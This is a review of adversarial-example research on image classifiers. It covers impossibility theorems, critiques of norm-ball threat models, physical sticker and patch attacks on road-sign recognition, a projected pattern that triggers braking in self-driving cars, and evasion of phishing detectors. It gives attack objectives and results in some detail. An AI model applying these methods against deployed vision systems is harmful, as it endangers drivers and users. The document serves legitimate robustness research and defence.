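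The inequality concerns the noisy copies and doesn't strictly cover the clean photograph at their centre. If the boundary between the classes is flat, the formula gives the photograph's exact distance from it. Ford and colleagues measured this distance with attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found values close to the flat-boundary prediction. The same formula gives the two-class radius in the certificate of Cohen and colleagues, who also reason from errors under noise but do so to prove that a smoothed classifier is safe.

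Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors on noisy pictures are two forms of the same weakness, so work on one should help with the other. They also suggest using noise to check defences, since a defence that merely hides its gradients does not improve accuracy on noisy pictures. This is probably the most useful result of the geometric approach. But it explains one kind of error by another, and does not explain why networks make so many errors on noisy pictures that people can still recognise.

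### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

The other theorems depend on photographs being spread out, and a rough calculation suggests that they aren't spread out enough. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If they were independent and Gaussian, a classifier with 9.2% clean error would make an error somewhere within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 for at least 75% of pictures. The adversarially trained network that Ilyas and colleagues tested had that clean error, but PGD limited to the same distance fooled it on only 29% of pictures. A better attack might fool it more often but is unlikely to reach 75%.

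Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so pictures vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. A classifier's errors can therefore be far from most pictures if they lie far out in a direction of large variation. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed by hand an error set, a half-space, that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. No known network makes its errors in the constructed set, but the set shows that geometry alone would allow far more robustness on MNIST than the ordinary network had.

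The cube theorem is very sensitive to $U$. When $\epsilon$ is 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 picture, the formula guarantees nothing once $U$ passes about two billion. In 3,072 dimensions, a class reaches that value if its pictures are spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.993. Real photographs fill far less of the original cube than that.

Shafahi and colleagues knew that $U$ could be enormous and tested the effect of the number of dimensions alone. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions, but they prove that the best possible robustness, relative to the length of a picture, stays the same. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but for adversarially trained networks, doubling the width of the digits doubled the change needed to fool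 them, consistent with the theorem. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 numbers. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues infer that the variety of the pictures in a class matters more than the number of pixels. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data and the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures.

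Fawzi and colleagues calculated their limit on robustness for two datasets, using a generator with 100 random inputs trained on each. For CIFAR-10, changing a picture by at most 10% of its length as a vector should be enough to alter the label of a quarter of all pictures, whatever the classifier. An ordinary wide network needed a change of only 0.02%, and one trained on PGD examples needed 0.2%. For SVHN, the limit was 36%, and the best of three networks reached 1.4%. The networks were therefore much less robust than the limit allows. However, the limit may be loose, and the generator only approximates real photographs.

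### Measuring concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, set out to test the assumption directly. For an error rate $\alpha$ and an attack size $\epsilon$, they define

$$h(\alpha, \epsilon) = \inf_{E}\ \big\{P(E_\epsilon) : P(E) \ge \alpha\big\},$$

the smallest probability that an error set of size $\alpha$ can have after it expands by $\epsilon$. No classifier with error rate $\alpha$ can have a lower robust error than this. In a strongly concentrated space, $h$ is close to 1 even when $\alpha$ is small.

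Nobody can search through all possible sets, and with a finite sample the search would also be misleading, because a complicated enough set can exclude every sampled picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore use only simple sets. For $L_\infty$ attacks, they find clusters of similar pictures, cover each cluster with a box, and take everything outside the boxes as the error set. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of boxes and the number of pictures grow together. With a limited number of boxes, the estimate tends to be too high, since some other set might expand less.

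The table compares their error sets with the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, at similar clean error rates.

| Dataset and $L_\infty$ limit | Error set | Error set after expansion | Network's clean error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network is close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration explains at most 29 of the 53 points of robust error, so at least 24 must have another cause. A smaller error set, of 5.94%, expanded to cover only 18.13% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. For $L_2$ attacks, the error sets were built from balls instead of boxes. These sets hardly grew on CIFAR-10, where one went from 5.14% to 5.83% at a distance of 0.49. On MNIST, where the attacks were larger, one grew from 1.02% to 4.15% at a distance of 3.16.

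These figures are strong evidence against the claim that concentration of measure makes today's level of fragility unavoidable. They don't show that anyone can train a better classifier, because an error set is only a region of space, and Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that a classifier which errs exactly there might be very hard or even impossible to learn. But in the same year, Carmon and colleagues reduced the robust error on CIFAR-10 to 37.5% by adding unlabelled images, so a good part of the gap was avoidable.

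Mahloujifar and colleagues also explain that their limits don't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues because the two results define a successful attack differently. In the concentration theorems, an attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the altered picture. Tsipras and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier's answer differs from the original picture's label, even if the attack has changed the correct label. The two definitions agree as long as small changes never alter the true class.

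### Data confined to small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reverse the argument by asking what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. A picture is safe from changes of size $\epsilon$ only if it lies at least $\epsilon$ inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 1 to 0.99 removes all but about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. Pal and colleagues prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all of its pictures in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

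Pal and colleagues call data "concentrated" when they are packed into small regions. The term is confusing because it means almost the opposite of concentration of measure, and the impossibility theorems apply to data that are spread out.

Pal and colleagues also require each class to have little probability within $2\epsilon$ of the regions of the others, since two classes could otherwise be concentrated in the same small region. They prove that a robust classifier exists when both conditions hold. In one of their examples, the first class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a pole on a high-dimensional sphere, and the second is spread evenly over the rest. The first class is packed so densely around the pole that a point's distance from it is equally likely to take any value up to 0.1. An attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can therefore move only a tenth of the first class across the boundary,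 and almost none of the second, most of which lies near the equator. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the density at the pole is infinite.

The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general way to find it. Pal and colleagues also do not measure whether photographs meet their conditions. They note that people recognise photographs robustly and infer that photographs probably occupy small regions.

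Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that data on a low-dimensional surface inside a high-dimensional space may also create a problem for training. Many directions lead away from such a surface, and the training data contain no information about what lies along them, so a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just beside it. On this account adversarial examples are common but avoidable, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust if the sample covers the surface densely enough. They also prove that adversarial training in balls around the training points uses data inefficiently. Their account can't be complete, since the attack on the concentric spheres found errors on the spheres themselves. But the two accounts are compatible, because a network can have errors of both kinds.

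### Later impossibility results

Two later papers support the pessimistic view without assuming anything about photographs. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, count all the images that a computer file can hold. They show that for any class containing at most half of these images, an attacker can change the label of nearly every image in the class by altering few of its values. An $n$ by $n$ picture in three colours has $3n^2$ values, and the attacker needs to alter on the order of $n$ of them. At Inception's resolution, their formula shows that altering at most 845 of the 268,203 values is enough for 99% of the images in the class. No proof that covers all classifiers can lower this bound much, because a classifier that only separates bright pictures from dark ones is about as robust as the theorem allows.

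The weakness of this result is that it covers only "nearly all" images, and almost every possible image looks like static. Photographs are such a tiny share that all of them could be among the exceptions, so the result doesn't limit the robust accuracy that researchers measure. It does correct a common intuition about what a small change is. Dai and Gifford overlay a line drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on random static, and in both cases a person sees a parachute. A line across a picture is a small change by the $L_0$ measure, since it alters only about $n$ pixels, but people notice it at once.

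Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, studies untrained networks with random weights. For a fixed input, he uses concentration of measure in the space of rotations to show that a small rotation is usually enough to flip the sign of the output. Rotating the input has the same effect as redrawing the random weights of the first layer. The proof requires no assumptions about the images. Earlier papers had shown the same for networks without convolutions, and some had proved that a single gradient step is enough to find such a change.

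The guarantee is modest in practice. For a network whose first layer connects every unit to all 3,072 inputs, and whose activation functions are symmetric about zero, the theorem gives a 91% chance that a change 18% as long as the input flips the sign. For convolutional layers, the bound depends on the number of channels at each position, and a photograph's three colour channels are too few to make it useful. The theorem also applies only to random weights, not trained ones. It suggests that networks are fragile before training, so training need not have created the weakness but has to remove it. Adversarial training removes part of it, so fragility at random weights can't prove that fragility is unavoidable.

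### Human vision as a counterexample

Human vision is the most obvious objection to any theorem about all classifiers. With enough time, people correctly label most CIFAR-10 pictures that have been attacked. Pal and colleagues rely on this robustness to argue that photographs must occupy small regions, and Fawzi and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that a smooth, high-dimensional generator could describe photographs. Both inferences would fail if people turned out to be fragile too.

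Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial examples on people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so they made the examples against a group of image networks at once and relied on them transferring to people. They first added a stage to the front of each network to imitate how the eye sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by random patterns that cut short further processing, and then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

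Participants might make some errors simply because the change makes the picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures with the same change turned upside down, which hides as much of the picture but no longer fools the networks. People made more errors with the adversarial change than with the flipped one. In another condition, the picture belonged to neither of the two classes on offer, and the change was designed to make networks assign it to one of them. People chose that class more often than chance would predict. Changes made for networks can therefore push human judgements in a chosen direction, so people and networks respond to some of the same patterns.

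The result is much weaker evidence of how robust people are. The changes were larger than the usual ImageNet limit and visible to anyone who looked for them. They also affected people far less than a direct attack affects undefended networks, which fail almost completely. A tenth of a second leaves little time for the later stages of vision, in which the brain compares what it sees with what it expects, and people with more time may correct their first impression. Some of the changes may also have worked by adding real features of the other class, such as altered edges around an animal's face, which would make the participants' answers partly right.

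However, the experiment can't show that people are robust, because it was a black-box attack. Networks also look fairly robust when the attacker has to guess how they work, as the transfer results of Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. A true comparison would need an attack that uses knowledge of how the target's brain works. Until someone can build one, the human counterexample rests on attacks designed for other systems.

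## The view that the standard threat model is the wrong one

The explanations so far differ on why classifiers fail inside a norm ball, but they all assume that the norm ball is the right test. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that a classifier could pass this test and be no safer from a real attacker. They found that well over fifty recent papers used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test picture and must keep any altered version within a small distance of the original. Many of these papers presented their defences as security measures, but hardly any discussed at length a system that someone would attack this way.

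### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model err. Under this definition, attackers differ in which inputs they can submit. The table is ordered roughly from the least freedom to the most.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | a given picture, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | none that they found convincing |
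| Content-preserving change | a given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | a pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks ordinary to a person | the disguised face of someone banned from a building, with guards watching |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain kind of content | an advertisement sent as an image to get past a spam filter |
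| Unconstrained input | anything at all | whatever a thief shows to a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

Someone streaming a pirated match has to show that particular match, but his viewers want to watch it and will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, so he has no reason to keep his changes small. A spammer makes an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. If a whole group is banned from a building, it can send whichever member is easiest to disguise.

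Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and could attack only with an indistinguishable change, and found none. An attacker who can't succeed with a faint change can usually try a more obvious one, though a fainter change may be easier to deny or take longer to discover.

### Pixel distance and what people see

Even if attackers did have to avoid notice, a norm ball would be a poor model of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik, all at the same $L_2$ distance from one original. Some look almost identical to it and others badly damaged. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is a large change under any of the usual norms. On an MNIST digit, such a shift can turn a white pixel at the edge of a stroke black. That is an $L_\infty$ change of 1.0, and the usual limit is 0.3. Raising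 $\epsilon$ enough to allow the shift would also allow pictures that look obviously different.

This criticism applies to papers that justify small changes on the grounds that people can't see them. It barely weakens Goodfellow's reason for using norm balls, which is to copy labels from nearby pictures. He thinks a better distance measure would be useful if it let researchers label more pictures or model a real threat.

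### The stop-sign argument

Papers most often gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and at any image size. He could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign.

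Signs also fall over in the wind, some junctions never had the sign they needed, and people wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to make the whole vehicle safe when the classifier misses a sign. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examines other popular examples in the same way. Someone who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would work even if people check the pictures. A forger who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum will be caught sooner if the sum visible in the image differs from the one the machine read.

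The argument is convincing about effort but less so about detection. Passersby can see that a sign is on the ground, whereas a sign that fools only machines might stay up for weeks. But an attacker also needs a motive, and Carlini and colleagues, who list road signs among their examples of security threats, concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

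### Who moves first

A defender's task is much easier if the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. Goodfellow's example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted writing that websites use to keep out automated programs. Here the website is the attacker, since it tries to fool the neural network, and it moves first. Researchers could train a network on the distorted text, and by 2013 they had broken these tests.

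The order can be written into the min-max objective. Let $R(\theta, a)$ be the error rate of a classifier with weights $\theta$ under an attack method $a$. Then

$$\max_a \min_\theta R(\theta, a) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_a R(\theta, a).$$

On the left the defender chooses $\theta$ after seeing the attack, and on the right the attacker chooses $a$ after seeing the classifier. The defender never does worse by moving second. In practice the difference is very large, and Goodfellow calls it the main reason that adversarial examples remain unsolved.

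White-box tests assume the defender moves first, since the attacker needs a finished model to study. But many papers never stated who moves first, and Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented some of the cycle in which one group published a detector and another broke it. A detector trained on known attacks can still help a defender who can update it.

Spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side keeps adapting to the other. Gilmer and colleagues praise an older filter that had no worst-case guarantee but dealt with deliberate misspellings, which spammers were actually using at the time.

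### One error used many times

Robust accuracy counts each test picture once, but a real attacker can search for one picture that causes an error and submit it every time. If a classifier has 99% robust accuracy on 10,000 pictures, the attacker can use any one of the 100 on which it fails.

An attacker may not even have to alter a picture. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, he submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, so this would take about 21 random pictures on average. Defending the network with PGD training lowered its clean accuracy to 87.3%, which makes it weaker against this attack because about 8 pictures would then be enough on average.

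Small visible alterations can fool a network just as easily. Gilmer and colleagues fooled the PGD-trained network by drawing a line across MNIST digits at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and didn't require the network's weights or training data. They also collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, with things like a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

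Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises clean error. Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a subsection of his own. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. FGSM, for example, picks one point in the ball around each picture. Together these points have no volume, but on most undefended networks nearly all of them are errors. A defence that removed these predictable errors could be worth some extra mistakes elsewhere.

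In his lecture he adds that, if two models made the same number of errors, he would prefer one random enough not to repeat the same mistake on the same input. This would at least hinder an attacker who resubmits one picture. The system around the classifier can also limit trial and error. For example, a social network could ban a user after one attempt to upload a forbidden image.

### What norm-ball research is for

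Goodfellow calls norm balls the *Drosophila* of adversarial robustness research, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. Defending against perturbations within a norm ball is a problem with clear rules and automatic scoring, but researchers still can't solve it.

Carlini and colleagues add that precise limits make a claim about a defence falsifiable. They also see a use outside security, because the wide gap between how well people and networks perform under attack suggests that they make decisions differently.

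Their main argument for norm balls as a security test is that a model which fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail against freer attackers. Let $S(x)$ be the set of pictures that an attacker may submit in place of $x$. If $S(x)$ contains the whole norm ball $B_\epsilon(x)$, then

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y] \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y],$$

so robust accuracy against the freer attacker can't be higher. This is sound for someone who uploads a file and knows the model. It is weaker for someone who puts a sticker on a sign, because he can't control every pixel that a camera records to within 8/255, and his options don't include the norm ball.

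Goodfellow had hoped that solving the toy problem of perturbations within a norm ball would lead to a simple idea that also worked outside the ball, perhaps a Bayesian network that models uncertainty. He called it disappointing that the best results came instead from training directly on the test measure, and that the gains did not carry over to other kinds of change.

The two sides are closer than they seem, partly because Goodfellow was on both. Gilmer and colleagues would let research on small changes continue, but they ask researchers either to name a real system and a plausible attacker, or to present the work as basic research on machine learning and drop the security claim.

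### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, carried out the stop-sign attack with black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. A physical change has to survive different distances, angles and lighting, so they optimised it over many photographs $x_i$ of signs, some with artificial changes in brightness and position:

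$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_i\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

The mask $M$ confines the change $\delta$ to the places where the stickers go. $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph $i$, and $J$ is the loss for the label $y^*$ that the attacker wants. NPS penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce. The places for the stickers come from an earlier optimization over the whole sign, with an $L_1$ penalty that concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive.

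The attack targeted a small network that recognised 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. The network classified the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour.

These figures depend on advantages that an attacker on the road wouldn't have. Eykholt and colleagues knew the network's weights and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on average, although it misclassified the sign 90% of the time.

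A car also needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene before labelling it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that a detector's imprecise boxes disrupt the pattern, because the sign appears in a slightly different place in each box. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved attack that fooled YOLO.

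The experiment partly supports both sides. Its stickers are plain to see and lie far outside the usual $L_\infty$ ball, as Gilmer and colleagues would expect, and knocking over the sign would have been easier. But the team found the stickers with gradient methods developed in norm-ball research.

### A patch that anyone can print

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that a change be small and produced an attack that needs no expertise to use. Gilmer was one of the authors. They replaced part of the picture with a brightly patterned patch, and trained it to work on any picture $x$, at any location $l$ and under any rotation or scaling $t$:

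$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into the picture and $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's label. A network that was 97% confident it saw a banana on a table became 99% confident it saw a toaster once they had put the printed patch beside the banana. The patch did much better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues explain this by the task itself: a classifier must give one label to a whole scene, so it learns to pick out the most striking object, and the patch is more striking than anything natural.

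This weakens the objection that adversarial attacks take too much skill. One person can design the patch, and others can download and print it without knowing anything about the scene or the model. The patch was less effective on a phone app that the team hadn't trained it against, where it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested norm-ball defences against such attacks by digitally simulating the stickers on 40 images of stop signs. The best PGD-trained network had under 50% accuracy against the stronger attacks, and randomized smoothing had slightly over 60%. They also tested an older attack on face recognition that prints a pattern on eyeglass frames. Accuracy against it was less than 40% with PGD training and often almost zero with smoothing.

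The networks had learned to resist the attack used in training, but it was the wrong attack. One PGD-trained face recogniser kept 73.62% accuracy against 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, while an undefended network kept 0%.

Wu and colleagues then kept adversarial training and changed only the attack. During training, the attacker could place a small rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern. To save time, the method slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then runs PGD inside it. A network trained this way kept over 90% accuracy against the stickers and recognised every unaltered stop sign. Its accuracy on all road signs, however, was about 95%, compared with 98.69% for an ordinary network. The method also did much better against the glasses, a shape not used in training.

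This is the best argument for studying norm balls as a toy problem. Training against norm-bounded perturbations gave little protection against stickers, but the same training method helped when used with a more realistic attacker. The result is limited because the stickers were digital and nobody in the study tried to design a new physical attack against the trained network.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

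*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from leading brands. The patterns were made using public models and were meant to hide stop signs and 25-mph signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers' transfer tests was 51.6%.

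One likely reason is that the cars store each sign they detect until they have passed the place where it applies. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If it succeeds 85% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so with a 15% chance at each of 20 such moments, it would register at least once 96% of the time.

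Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this in mind. The success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. This supports the advice of Gilmer and colleagues to study whole systems, though the two combinations that always worked show that a commercial product can be vulnerable to an attack developed on a public model.

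### What real attackers do

Criminals who imitate banks and social networks already have to get past image-recognition software. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven such programs on 451,514 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. The programs recognise fake websites by their resemblance to real brands. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or login form, and others showed the logo in a different colour or font, including one that replaced the lower-case "facebook" with "FACEBOOK".

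These are content-preserving changes, and a victim can see all of them. Ji and colleagues also made small gradient-based changes to logos themselves, which defeated several of the programs and transferred between them. The weakness that norm-ball research describes therefore exists in this setting, but attackers often don't need to exploit it.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, with help from large companies. In slides for the paper, Apruzzese (2023) describes phishing pages that got past a working detector. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group's observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion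 detector.

Many supposed real-world adversarial attacks were demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known examples, mainly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a live product without malice, and it was unclear who would do so maliciously.

The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack may go unnoticed and a company that discovers one may not publish it. Attackers also use the easiest method that works. If detectors could handle missing logos and changed fonts, gradient attacks might become worth the effort. These attacks also take less effort than they did in 2018, because AI agents can now write the code.

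### A striped pattern and a braking car

A physical attack from September 2026 shows that a real weakness can lie far outside the norm ball. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The pattern made a self-driving vehicle's perception system judge part of the car to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger braking.

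The attack targets depth estimation rather than classification. A stereo system has two cameras side by side, and it finds the same point in both pictures. With focal length $F$, a distance $b$ between the cameras and an offset $s$ between the two positions of the point, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{Fb}{s}.$$

If a pattern repeats, the system can match one stripe with its neighbour. The offset is then wrong by the width of one repeat, and if it is too large, the object seems too close. The team found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models, and a small pattern in the right place was enough to cause the error.

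The pattern is simple and easy to see, and a fence can produce the same error without an attacker. The team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repetition and avoid choosing a false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, rather than training on more examples of them.

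## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others

Wu and colleagues tested PGD-trained networks against simulated stickers. The networks did badly, although they withstood the small changes used in their training. Stickers are an extreme case, and a milder test is to keep the changes small but measure them with a different norm, or to rotate the picture slightly. If robustness carried over between changes as similar as these, researchers could train against one convenient attack and expect protection from many others.

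### The robust MNIST network outside its norm ball

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues invited attacks on their PGD-trained MNIST network, under the rule that no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the rule. Their attack minimises

$$c\, f(x', t) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f$ measures how far the network is from giving the label $t$, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The $L_1$ term makes the attack prefer large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

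They made their examples on three ordinary networks and transferred them to the robust one. When any wrong label counted as a success, the robust network misclassified 94.5% of the examples, with an average $L_1$ change of 34. PGD reached 99.9%, but only with an $\epsilon$ of 0.8 and an average $L_1$ change of 270.

Sharma and Chen judged by eye that their digits were still readable. But an $L_1$ change of 34 is large for MNIST. Among the digits Goodfellow compared, the closest pair with different labels, a 7 and a 9, was only 19.9 apart. Some of the successful examples may therefore have turned into a different digit.

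In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) set tighter limits and used many attacks, including some that need no gradient. The table gives the share of digits still classified correctly under every attack.

| Network | Clean | $L_\infty$ 0.3 | $L_2$ 1.5 | $L_0$ 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
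| Ordinary, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

PGD training made the network somewhat more robust to $L_2$ changes but less robust to $L_0$ changes. On a typical digit, altering four pixels was enough to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

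Schott and colleagues' own defence, analysis by synthesis, trains a separate image generator for each digit and picks the digit whose generator best reproduces the image. It resists $L_2$ and $L_0$ changes well but hardly resists $L_\infty$ changes. Adding the rounding step makes it more robust to $L_\infty$ changes but less robust to $L_2$ changes. Its gradients are hard to compute, so its measured robustness may be too high, although the team designed an attack specifically for it. On CIFAR-10, a first version had only 54% clean accuracy.

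A classifier that is robust to $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 is also robust to $L_2$ changes of up to 0.3, because a change of that $L_2$ length can't alter any pixel by more than 0.3. But an $L_2$ limit of 1.5 lets an attacker turn two black pixels white, which the $L_\infty$ limit doesn't allow, so robustness isn't guaranteed to carry over that far. Goodfellow pointed out in 2018 that certificates have the same limitation, since each one covers a particular norm ball.

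The robust MNIST network also looked safer against other norms than it was. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a copy and attacked it with $L_2$ changes of up to 2. PGD left 78.1% accuracy, while a gradient-free attack left 14.0%. They traced the difference to the threshold filters in the network's first layer. An $L_2$ attacker can make a black pixel bright enough to pass the threshold of about 0.3, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so it can't guide PGD to the right pixel.

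### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, fooled networks just by rotating pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their width. These changes can alter nearly every pixel, but a person still sees the same object. Because there were only three numbers to choose (the angle and two shifts), the researchers could try 775 combinations on each picture.

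| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
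| ImageNet | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, $L_\infty$ training made the network much easier to fool with rotations and shifts, but on CIFAR-10 it made little difference. Rotating a picture can cut off its corners, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had only 6.6% accuracy when a wide black border was added first so that nothing was cut off.

Gradient attacks are poor at finding harmful rotations and shifts because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and position change. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 62.7% after 200 gradient steps but 20.1% under the worst of ten random tries. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts at each step. They also took a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture. Together, these methods raised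 worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Training against rotations and shifts lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on ImageNet. The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness is therefore much milder for these changes than for $L_\infty$ noise.

### A task in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a network sometimes has to choose between kinds of robustness. They used the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature and its $d$ weak features, whose mean is $\eta$ or $-\eta$ depending on the class. An $L_\infty$ attacker can move every feature by $2\eta$. An $L_1$ attacker can make changes that add up to 2, enough to turn the strong feature from 1 into $-1$. If $A_\infty$ and $A_1$ are a classifier's accuracies against the two attackers, then

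$$\frac{A_\infty + A_1}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

Giving every input the same label already achieves this.

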